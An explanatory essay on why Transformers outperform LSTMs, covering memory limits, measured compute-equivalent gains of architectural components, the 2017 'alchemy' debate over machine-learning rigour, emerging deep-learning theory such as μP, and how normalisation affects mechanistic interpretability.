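Even with stable gradients, a recurrent network can lose information that doesn't fit into its fixed-size state. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how much earlier text a trained LSTM used. They shortened the text, or shuffled or replaced parts of it, and checked how much worse the LSTM's predictions became.

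The LSTM used about 200 tokens of context, and removing everything earlier raised perplexity by only about 1%. Word order mattered only within the last 50 tokens. Replacing the words before those with random text did make predictions worse, so the LSTM still retained rough information about the topic from them. Predictions of rare words benefited from more than 200 tokens of context, while predictions of words like "the" relied on only about the last ten.

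The LSTM was also poor at repeating distant words. When a word had last appeared more than 50 tokens earlier, replacing that occurrence with a different word made no difference to the prediction. Adding a cache helped a lot. A cache is a simple mechanism, similar to attention, that stores earlier words and looks them up when a similar context recurs.

Khandelwal and colleagues also trained LSTMs with different sizes, dropout rates and numbers of steps over which the gradient could travel back. These changes affected the overall perplexity but not how the benefit of context fell with distance, so cutting off the gradient too early is unlikely to be the only reason for the fuzzy memory. However, the altered texts were unlike anything in training, so the tests may exaggerate how much the LSTM depended on each feature.

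*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports the same weakness. LSTMs with the same data, context length and number of parameters as Transformers predicted tokens near the start of a text equally well, but fell behind on later ones. A general flaw in the LSTMs' layers should have hurt predictions everywhere, so a deficit only on later tokens points to a problem with memory, or with learning to use it.

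The limit is clearest when a model has to copy text exactly. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits of information, so a state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can store at most about 4,200 such tokens, and a trained network will store fewer. Attention has no such limit, because its memory grows with the text. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a Transformer with only two layers can copy exponentially long strings, while any model with a fixed-size state fails once the string is long enough. The paper also tested pretrained language models and found that Transformers were much better than state-space models at copying and retrieving information from a text.

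Attention does not perform best on every test of this kind. In one of Danieli and colleagues' artificial tasks, which required following a chain of several references, a single recurrent layer of either type reached 100%, while a single attention layer reached 78%. Several lookups in a row are difficult for one attention layer, though real Transformers have many. Copying a long text, however, is difficult for any model with a fixed-size state, and no stabilisation method makes that state larger.

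### Putting a number on the architecture

Researchers often measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation, its gain is 10. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the Transformer's gain statistically from 103 published Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent. The estimate was about 7, compared with about 20,000 for all algorithmic improvements over nine years. Because gains multiply, the paper compares their logarithms, which makes the Transformer's share about 20%.

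*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes a much larger figure of 60 from the same work. Published models differ in data, tuning and much else, so a statistical estimate can easily attribute the effects of these other differences to the architecture, or the reverse. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained their own models.

They first changed one component of a small modern Transformer at a time and measured how much computation each modern choice saved:

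| Modern choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GeLU, an activation function without a gate | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding | The wave-based encoding of 2017 | 1.44 |
| RMSNorm before each part | RMSNorm after each addition | 1.87 |
| Cosine learning-rate decay | Other common schedules | Below 1.05 |
| AdamW, a version of Adam | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |

Position encoding gives attention the position of each word in the text. The "Retro Transformer" combined the older activation function, encoding and schedule with layer normalisation after each addition, as in 2017. The product of the separate gains implied that it would need 3.55 times as much computation, but it needed only 1.33 times as much according to the fitted curves, or 2.7 times according to individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting an old engine in a modern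 car, where it may do worse than in the car it was built for.

They then compared the Modern and Retro Transformers with an LSTM at many sizes. They assumed that no model can get below a loss of 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable, and fitted a curve to the rest of the loss $L$ as the computation $C$ increased:

$$L - 1.9 = A\, C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra computation pays off. From its value one can calculate how much more computation a model needs to halve the part of the loss above 1.9:

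| Model | $\alpha$ | Extra computation to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times |

The two Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the changes made since 2017 gave a roughly constant advantage. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. In speech recognition, Droppo and Elibol had also found in 2021 that Transformers benefit more from scale than LSTMs.

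These comparisons measure computation in arithmetic operations, not hours, so the Transformer's advantage in parallel training can't be the cause. The training sequences also had only 128 tokens, fewer than the roughly 200 that Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM could use. Neither parallel training nor memory for very long texts therefore explains this gap, though both may add to the Transformer's lead in other settings.

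### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the amounts of computation used for leading models. At the 2017 level, the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer would be a factor of about 77. At the 2023 level, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, they estimated a total gain over the LSTM of a factor of 3,360. This gain is roughly the product of three factors: 352 from switching from the LSTM to a 2017-style Transformer, 3.7 from dividing computation better between model size and data, and 2.6 from all other changes.

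The figure of 352 is far less certain than 7.9 or 29. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and training it took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The extrapolation extends to about 65,000 times that many operations. Changing the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, moves the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860.

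The curves fit the measurements closely, so the main risk is that one architecture was poorly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, trying eight values at each of 11 sizes. They also found that removing dropout lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs may exist. The gradient in the LSTM also went back only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could learn from all 128. This followed earlier practice, but it may have kept the LSTM from learning some longer relationships.

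Because the gap grows, the measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary Transformers stays twofold.

### What the experiment left in place

The Retro Transformer still had residual connections, layer normalisation, warm-up, gradient clipping and AdamW, so its small loss of compute efficiency doesn't show that stabilisation methods hardly matter. Gundlach and colleagues only moved the normalisation and changed its formula. They tested the swap from AdamW to plain gradient descent separately, and those runs were notably less stable. They also point out that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules can make training more reliable even when they save little computation. A compute-equivalent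 gain measured on small, successful runs doesn't capture the value of preventing a large run from failing.

The LSTM had clipping, warm-up, AdamW, careful initial weights and its own gates, so it was not short of every stabilisation method. It lacked the block that surrounds attention in a Transformer. Danieli and colleagues' LSTM variant had a similar block:

| Feature | Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM | Retro Transformer | Danieli and colleagues' LSTM variant |
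|---|---|---|---|
| Layers or blocks | 1 | Up to 16 | 24 to 32 |
| Residual connections | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normalisation between layers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feed-forward layers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens per training sequence | 128 | 128 | 2,048 |
| Tokens the gradient can cross | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |

Gundlach and colleagues had a good reason to use a single layer, since two layers did worse at every size they tested. However, they did not report results for a deeper LSTM with residual connections and normalisation, so their result can't show whether more layers would have helped with those additions.

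As models grew, Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM fell further behind their Transformer, but Danieli and colleagues' recurrent models overtook theirs. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that at the scale of Danieli and colleagues' largest models, a plain LSTM would need more than a thousand times the Transformer's computation.

Part of the plain LSTM's deficit plausibly comes from lacking the surrounding block rather than from lacking attention, though neither study tested this. Residual connections and normalisation may explain some of that part, but so may the feed-forward layers or the greater depth. The diagonal matrices and short convolution in Danieli and colleagues' recurrent models may also have helped them catch up. The finding that LSTMs fall behind only later in a text suggests that attention also has an advantage of its own.

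To separate these effects, researchers could put Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM cell in the Retro Transformer's block, let the gradient cross all 128 tokens and fit the curve again. If the exponent rose from 0.067 to nearly 0.089, the block or the longer gradient path would explain most of the growing gap. If it stayed near 0.067, the evidence that attention causes the gap would be much stronger.

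## Do these heuristics make modern architectures hard to explain scientifically?

Putting an LSTM cell into a Transformer's block would be a simple controlled experiment, but researchers have usually adopted a method first and looked for the reason it works years later. Critics of this habit claim that nobody can tell which component makes an architecture succeed, and that nobody can interpret what a trained network computes. These claims are independent, since engineers might know exactly why a network trains well and still not know how it recognises a cat.

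The stabilisation methods make the first problem harder because they interact and many comparisons have been careless. They contribute much less to the second, which only normalisation clearly makes harder.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Alchemy produced useful medicines and glass even though its practitioners believed false theories.

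One example was a linear network with two layers, which multiplies its input by two matrices. It had to reproduce a linear map with a condition number of 10²⁰, meaning that the map stretches one direction 10²⁰ times as much as another. Gradient descent made fast progress and then became very slow, although it had not reached a minimum. An algorithm that takes the curvature of the loss into account solved the problem almost exactly. After a colleague objected that 10²⁰ was rather high, Rahimi and Recht reported in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that a condition number of 10⁵ gave similar behaviour.

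A simple model helps explain this example. Suppose each direction has one weight $a$ in the first layer and one weight $b$ in the second, and their product should equal a target $s$. With a loss of $(ab-s)^2/2$, the curvature near the solution $a=b=\sqrt s$ is $2s$. If the largest target is 1, the learning rate has to stay below 1 for training to remain stable. At a rate of 0.5, a direction with a target of 10⁻⁵ reduces the difference between its product and its target by only a hundred-thousandth per step, so it needs about 69,000 steps to halve that difference.

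Rahimi's other example was batch normalisation. He complained that the field explained it as reducing internal covariate shift, without clearly defining the shift or showing experimentally that reducing it helps.

Rahimi also mentioned a training run that broke after someone changed how a program rounds numbers. The addendum concedes that this was an ordinary software bug. The change had rounded Adam's $\beta_2$ setting from 0.999 to 1, which made both the running average $v$ and its correction $1-\beta_2^t$ zero, so the program divided zero by zero.

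Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with convergence guarantees. He compared these researchers to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are somewhere else.

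The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* that someone who wants to understand the terrain, rather than find the keys, can sensibly start where it is easiest to see and work outwards.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important and speed up progress. He thought the problem was teaching rather than theory. People like LeCun had developed good intuitions by running more experiments than almost anyone else, while newcomers saw only entire models that seemed to work by magic. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems to let others catch up. The addendum also prioritises better experiments over more mathematics.

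The two sides therefore disagreed less than their tone suggested. LeCun's examples show that theory often follows invention, but researchers can run controlled experiments without waiting for a theory. Santurkar and colleagues undermined the covariate-shift explanation in 2018 by adding noise to a normalised network, an experiment that was already possible in 2015.

### Speculation that turned into fact

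The covariate-shift explanation spread through repetition. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, cited it as an example of speculation presented as explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) never specified how to measure the shift, but wrote as if stating technical facts. In the same year, Noh, Hong and Han wrote that it was "well known" that the shift makes deep networks very hard to optimise.

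The name "internal covariate shift" added to the confusion. In statistics, covariate shift already meant a change in the inputs that leaves the relationship between inputs and correct answers the same. By 2018, a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift" listed the batch normalisation paper first.

Lipton and Steinhardt also criticised mathematics that serves mainly to impress. The paper that introduced Adam contains a convergence theorem for convex losses, in which every local minimum is a global minimum, but people mostly use Adam to train neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The proof later turned out to be wrong. People kept using Adam, which suggests that their trust in it did not depend on the theorem.

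Lipton and Steinhardt included examples from their own papers and suspected that reviewers reward technical novelty and equations. In their 2018 preprint, they also named complacency as a possible cause, since rapid progress had encouraged the attitude that strong results excuse weak arguments.

Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, did not claim to know why gated feed-forward layers worked. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), he tested them in a Transformer that fills in missing pieces of text. Gated layers have three weight matrices instead of two, so he made them a third narrower to keep the number of weights the same. The table gives the final losses from this paper and from a later study, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), by Narang and colleagues at Google. The losses are comparable only within a column.

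| Feed-forward layer | Gated | Shazeer | Narang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | 1.677 | 1.865 |
| GELU | No | 1.679 | 1.863 |
| Swish | No | 1.683 | 1.865 |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | Yes | 1.663 | 1.834 |
| ReGLU (ReLU gate) | Yes | 1.645 | 1.832 |
| GEGLU (GELU gate) | Yes | 1.633 | 1.807 |
| SwiGLU (swish gate) | Yes | 1.636 | – |
| Bilinear (no activation function) | Product only | 1.648 | – |

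SwiGLU gives about 4% lower perplexity than ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success of these layers, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

In Shazeer's own table, however, the bilinear layer did better than the original sigmoid gate. The bilinear layer multiplies two linear signals, so it has no gate that can close. Shazeer also trained each version in four shorter runs, where the difference was about four times the typical variation between runs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the multiplication itself rather than from gating in the LSTM's sense.

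Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, have since proposed an explanation. They compared how similar the gradients of a network's output are for two different examples, $x$ and $x'$. In a very wide two-layer network, multiplying by a second linear signal changes this similarity $K$ to

$$\tilde K(x,x') \approx K(x,x')\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. For two unrelated examples, $x\cdot x'/d$ is close to zero, so their gradients become less alike and learning one interferes less with learning the other. With $n$ random training examples, the condition number of the table of similarities falls from the order of $n/d$ to the order of $n/d^2$. The limit on the number of training steps is proportional to this condition number. For $d = 100$ and $n = 100{,}000$, it would fall from about 1,000 to about 10, ignoring constant factors.

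The theory assumes that the weights hardly move during training, which isn't realistic for a large language model. It also doesn't predict the size of the effect. A hundredfold improvement in a theoretical limit is far from the 1.17-fold saving in computation that Gundlach and colleagues measured for SwiGLU. An experiment by Lyu and colleagues is more convincing. They found that the gap between training and test loss was similar with and without gating, in both GPT-2 and a vision Transformer, which suggests that gated layers help mainly by speeding up training rather than by reducing overfitting.

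### Why comparisons mislead

Many papers also credit a new architecture with improvements that came from better tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt cite the example of Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, who re-evaluated recurrent language models in 2017 using an automatic search for good settings. They found that a standard LSTM did better than the newer designs that had supposedly surpassed it. So when the Transformer appeared that same year, published scores were a poor guide to what an LSTM could do.

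Narang and colleagues did something similar for Transformers, testing many proposed changes in the same code. Most did not help meaningfully. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automatic search for better architectures, ended with a loss of 1.890, slightly worse than the ordinary Transformer's 1.865. Gated layers were among the exceptions, but Shazeer was a co-author, so this wasn't entirely independent confirmation. Most of the changes that helped were either minor or came from the codebase used for the tests, so Narang and colleagues suspected that success depends on implementation details. They also largely kept the original training settings, which may have put some variants at a disadvantage.

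Even with perfect tuning, a method's contribution cannot always be given as a single number. Suppose a model scores 50 without methods A and B, 58 with either one, and 60 with both. Adding A to the bare model raises the score by 8 points, while removing A from the full model lowers it by only 2. Both measurements are correct, because A's effect depends on whether B is present. Normalisation and small residual branches overlap in this way, since either can keep a deep ResNet trainable. Gundlach and colleagues also found overlap among several modern components, whose combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains.

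Methods can also depend on each other. If A and B each do nothing alone but together raise a model's score by 10 points, removing either one lowers the score by 10 points, and the two drops add up to twice the total gain.

Testing every combination of methods would settle such questions. Six methods that can each be on or off give 64 combinations, and trying eight learning rates for each takes 512 runs. This is feasible for a small model but not for one that takes months to train.

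Rahimi and Recht also note in their addendum that practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent or Adam can train them, so a faster optimiser may give worse test results on the same architectures. This would reflect how people selected the architectures rather than a fault in the optimiser. Adam's advantage on Transformers may come partly from such selection, since Noci and colleagues eliminated that advantage in a small model by changing the network.

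### Craft knowledge and competition

Much of this know-how spreads informally, through shared code and advice from colleagues, and is easily lost, as the early advice on the LSTM's forget bias was.

Competition on benchmarks lets methods spread even if nobody can explain why they work. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes how researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, do whatever they like with the first, and rank their models on the second. ResNet's inventors, for example, won the ImageNet competition without knowing why their plain networks had failed.

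In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the sociologists Koch and Peterson trace this system to the late 1980s, when funding for AI had collapsed and the US government began to demand measurable progress on practical tasks. Benchmarks gave researchers a clear goal and let the field absorb newcomers quickly. According to Koch and Peterson, benchmarks also discouraged exploration and helped create a monoculture of ever larger deep-learning models.

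A ranking also depends on the choice of test. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that many factors besides an algorithm's quality can make it look superior. On the Long Range Arena, for instance, Transformers would not look like the best architecture.

Sculley, Snoek, Rahimi and colleagues argued in *Winner's Curse?* (2018) that standards of evidence had not kept up with the pace of the field. They recommended that researchers report how they tuned their models, remove components one at a time, and break results down by type of example. Sculley was later the lead author of *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which praised competition. The two positions are compatible because a well-run competition can show which model is better, while the earlier recommendations were largely about finding out why.

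Commercial pressure also makes modern architectures harder to explain, because a company whose large training run keeps failing needs a working fix within days. DeepSeek, for example, used two fixes for loss spikes in its V4 models without being able to fully explain why they worked.

### The case that a theory is coming

The most thorough reply to the pessimists is *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a long paper by Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues (2026). They concede that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. But they argue that networks are hard to explain because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden. Every weight, gradient and activation can be measured, and experiments are easy to repeat, advantages that most sciences lack. They expect a theory that resembles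 mechanics in physics and predicts averages and other summary statistics of training rather than the behaviour of each weight.

Part of their evidence comes from simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, such as deep linear networks, which include Rahimi's example. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues solved the training of these networks under special starting conditions and showed that they learn strongly stretched directions first and weakly stretched ones much later. The slow training Rahimi described in his alchemy speech therefore already had at least a partial explanation.

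The clearest practical success is a rule for setting the learning rate. Developers used to find that the best rate changed as they made a model wider, so settings from a small model didn't carry over. The reason is a difference between random weights and trained ones. When a unit adds up $n$ inputs with random weights, the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only with $\sqrt n$. But the weight updates are matched to the inputs, so their effects add up without cancelling. If Adam changes every weight by about $\eta$, the unit's output changes by an amount proportional to $n\eta$. To keep this change the same at every width, the learning rate in the hidden layers has to follow

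$$\eta = \frac{\eta_0}{n}$$

If 0.01 is the best learning rate at a width of 256, the best rate at a width of 4,096 should be about 0.0006. Greg Yang and colleagues derived a full set of such rules, called the maximal update parameterisation or μP, which let developers tune a small model and reuse the settings in a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the proof concerns infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the rules work so well at ordinary widths.

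A similar analysis applies to depth. If a network has $L$ residual branches, multiplying each by $1/\sqrt L$ makes the signal on the main path wander randomly from layer to layer, while multiplying each by $1/L$ makes it change smoothly. Both prevent the signal from blowing up, but Transformers trained in these two ways learn qualitatively different solutions. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which matters more.

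Theorists have also modelled training at the edge of stability. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2025 that, when the gradient is computed from the whole dataset, the averaged path of the weights closely follows smooth gradient descent with an added penalty on curvature. The learning rate influences the strength of this penalty, so the result gives a quantitative account of what a large learning rate does besides speeding up training.

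There is a similarly exact result for normalisation. Each step of plain gradient descent increases the squared length of a normalised unit's weight vector by exactly $\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient.

Finally, different networks often behave alike. Simon and colleagues cite studies in which convolutional networks and Transformers performed about equally well on images when trained with the same recipe and equal amounts of computation and data. This suggests that the training recipe accounted for part of the Transformer's apparent lead in vision, though it doesn't show the same for language.

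### Objections to the new theory

Simon and colleagues anticipate the objection that people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They answer that large, successful networks are recent, that many more researchers now work on the question, and that most major sciences took at least several decades to develop. They also respond to the objection that solvable networks are far too primitive to explain a language model, saying that partial theories such as μP are useful even if nobody can explain the whole model. Others argue that the field needs a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues say it needs both.

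The researcher LawrenceC was not persuaded, writing in *Quick Paper Review* that the theory had mostly explained known facts and that engineers had told him it didn't help with large language models. He accepted μP as an exception but pointed out that one can derive such rules from a toy model without the heavy mathematics. The theory also seemed unambitious to him because it isn't meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned.

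A few days later, LawrenceC partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of μP as the work of one brilliant person, but then read earlier papers on how signals travel forwards and backwards through a network with random weights. Yang had built on this research, so LawrenceC now saw a tradition that had progressed cumulatively and made predictions that held up in practice. He still doubted the stronger claim that there will be a theory of why particular architectures work.

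This history counts against the idea that stabilisation methods hinder science. Glorot and Bengio's work on initialisation addressed the same basic problem as those papers, how to keep signals from vanishing or exploding. Work on a practical trick thus helped lead to the theory's best practical result.

The theory has not yet explained most of the tricks. Simon and colleagues hope that future solvable models might help explain the roles of depth, normalisation layers, residual connections, attention and gated layers. They call it fundamentally unclear why some optimisers work better than others. They also can't say why sharpness tends to rise during training in realistic networks, or predict from first principles how quickly the loss falls as models grow.

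Even a complete theory of stable training would not fully explain the Transformer's success. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, also by LawrenceC, recounts a 2016 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels. The networks learned the labels anyway. An Inception network reached 95.2% accuracy on its ImageNet training images, although what it had learned could not help it classify new ones. The same architecture and much the same training procedure can therefore produce a network that generalises or one that only memorises, depending on the data. Stabilisation methods can explain why the training loss falls, but not fully why a low training loss leads to good predictions on new text.

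In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and Van Der Schaar (2025) argue that researchers should use surprising results to improve general theories rather than treat each one as a separate puzzle. Batch normalisation, for example, has several explanations that each fit only some networks. An account of how any method keeps signals and updates at a suitable size would be more useful, because it would also apply to future methods.

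### Reading what a trained network computes

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal steps behind a trained network's answers. Residual connections help because the vector at the end of the main path is a sum of everything the attention and feed-forward parts have added. If the model went straight from this sum to its word scores, researchers could split any word's score into one contribution from each part.

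Layer normalisation prevents an exact split. Let $b_0$ be the vector at the bottom of the network, $b_1$ to $b_N$ what the parts add, and $u$ the output weights for one word. The score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{u \cdot (b_0 + b_1 + \dots + b_N)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size by which the final normalisation divides. (Subtracting the mean causes no trouble, because it is a linear step that researchers can absorb into the weights.) The problem is that $\sigma$ depends on all the parts at once.

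Suppose one part adds (3, 0), another adds (0, 4), and a word's score is the first entry after RMSNorm. The sum is (3, 4), its root mean square is 3.54, and the score is 0.85. The second part adds nothing to the first entry, but removing it lowers the root mean square to 2.12 and raises the score to 1.41. Researchers often avoid this by holding the root mean square $\sigma$ at its normal value when they remove a part, but this ignores a real effect. In a model with hundreds of entries and dozens of parts, the effect of a single part is usually smaller than in this example.

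Some researchers leave normalisation out. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small Transformer does modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock face, after training it without layer normalisation. Larger language models usually need normalisation during training but may not need it afterwards. In 2024, Heimersheim took a trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, replaced the changing $\sigma$ in each normalisation layer with a fixed number, and continued training on about 500 million tokens so that the other weights could adapt. The loss rose by only about 0.05, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by half a percentage point.

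Baroni and colleagues (2025) extended this to every size of GPT-2. For the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss rose by 0.03. The extra training needed grew more slowly than model size, which suggests that the method could work for larger models. By contrast, all five of Gu and colleagues' GPT-2 models diverged when trained without normalisation from the start. These models seem to need normalisation during their initial training, but it can be removed afterwards.

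Removing normalisation made interpretation easier in one respect, because a word's score in the new models could be split exactly into contributions. Baroni and colleagues also looked at neurons that seem to regulate GPT-2's confidence. Like the second part in the example above, these neurons lower all the scores by lengthening the main path's vector, without favouring any word. They had no effect in the models without normalisation.

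But attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate. This common method uses the gradient to estimate how the output would change if one internal value were replaced with its value from another text. Its errors must therefore come mainly from other nonlinear steps, such as attention. The extra training also changes the weights, so an explanation of the new model may not be entirely true of the original.

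DyT, the tanh layer that can replace normalisation, might be a compromise. It treats each entry separately, so a part that adds nothing to an entry can't affect that entry's value at that layer. But tanh is nonlinear, so contributions to the same entry don't simply add up.

Most of the difficulty in interpreting networks has causes other than these heuristics. Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, and researchers have no agreed mathematical definition of the features they look for. On the standard view, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things. None of the six stabilisation methods causes this mixing.

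Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if their positive and negative activations are considered separately. Nearly all open language models use normalisation and residual connections, so if his estimate holds for other models, these methods don't stop neurons from having clear roles. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have the harder task of working out how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.
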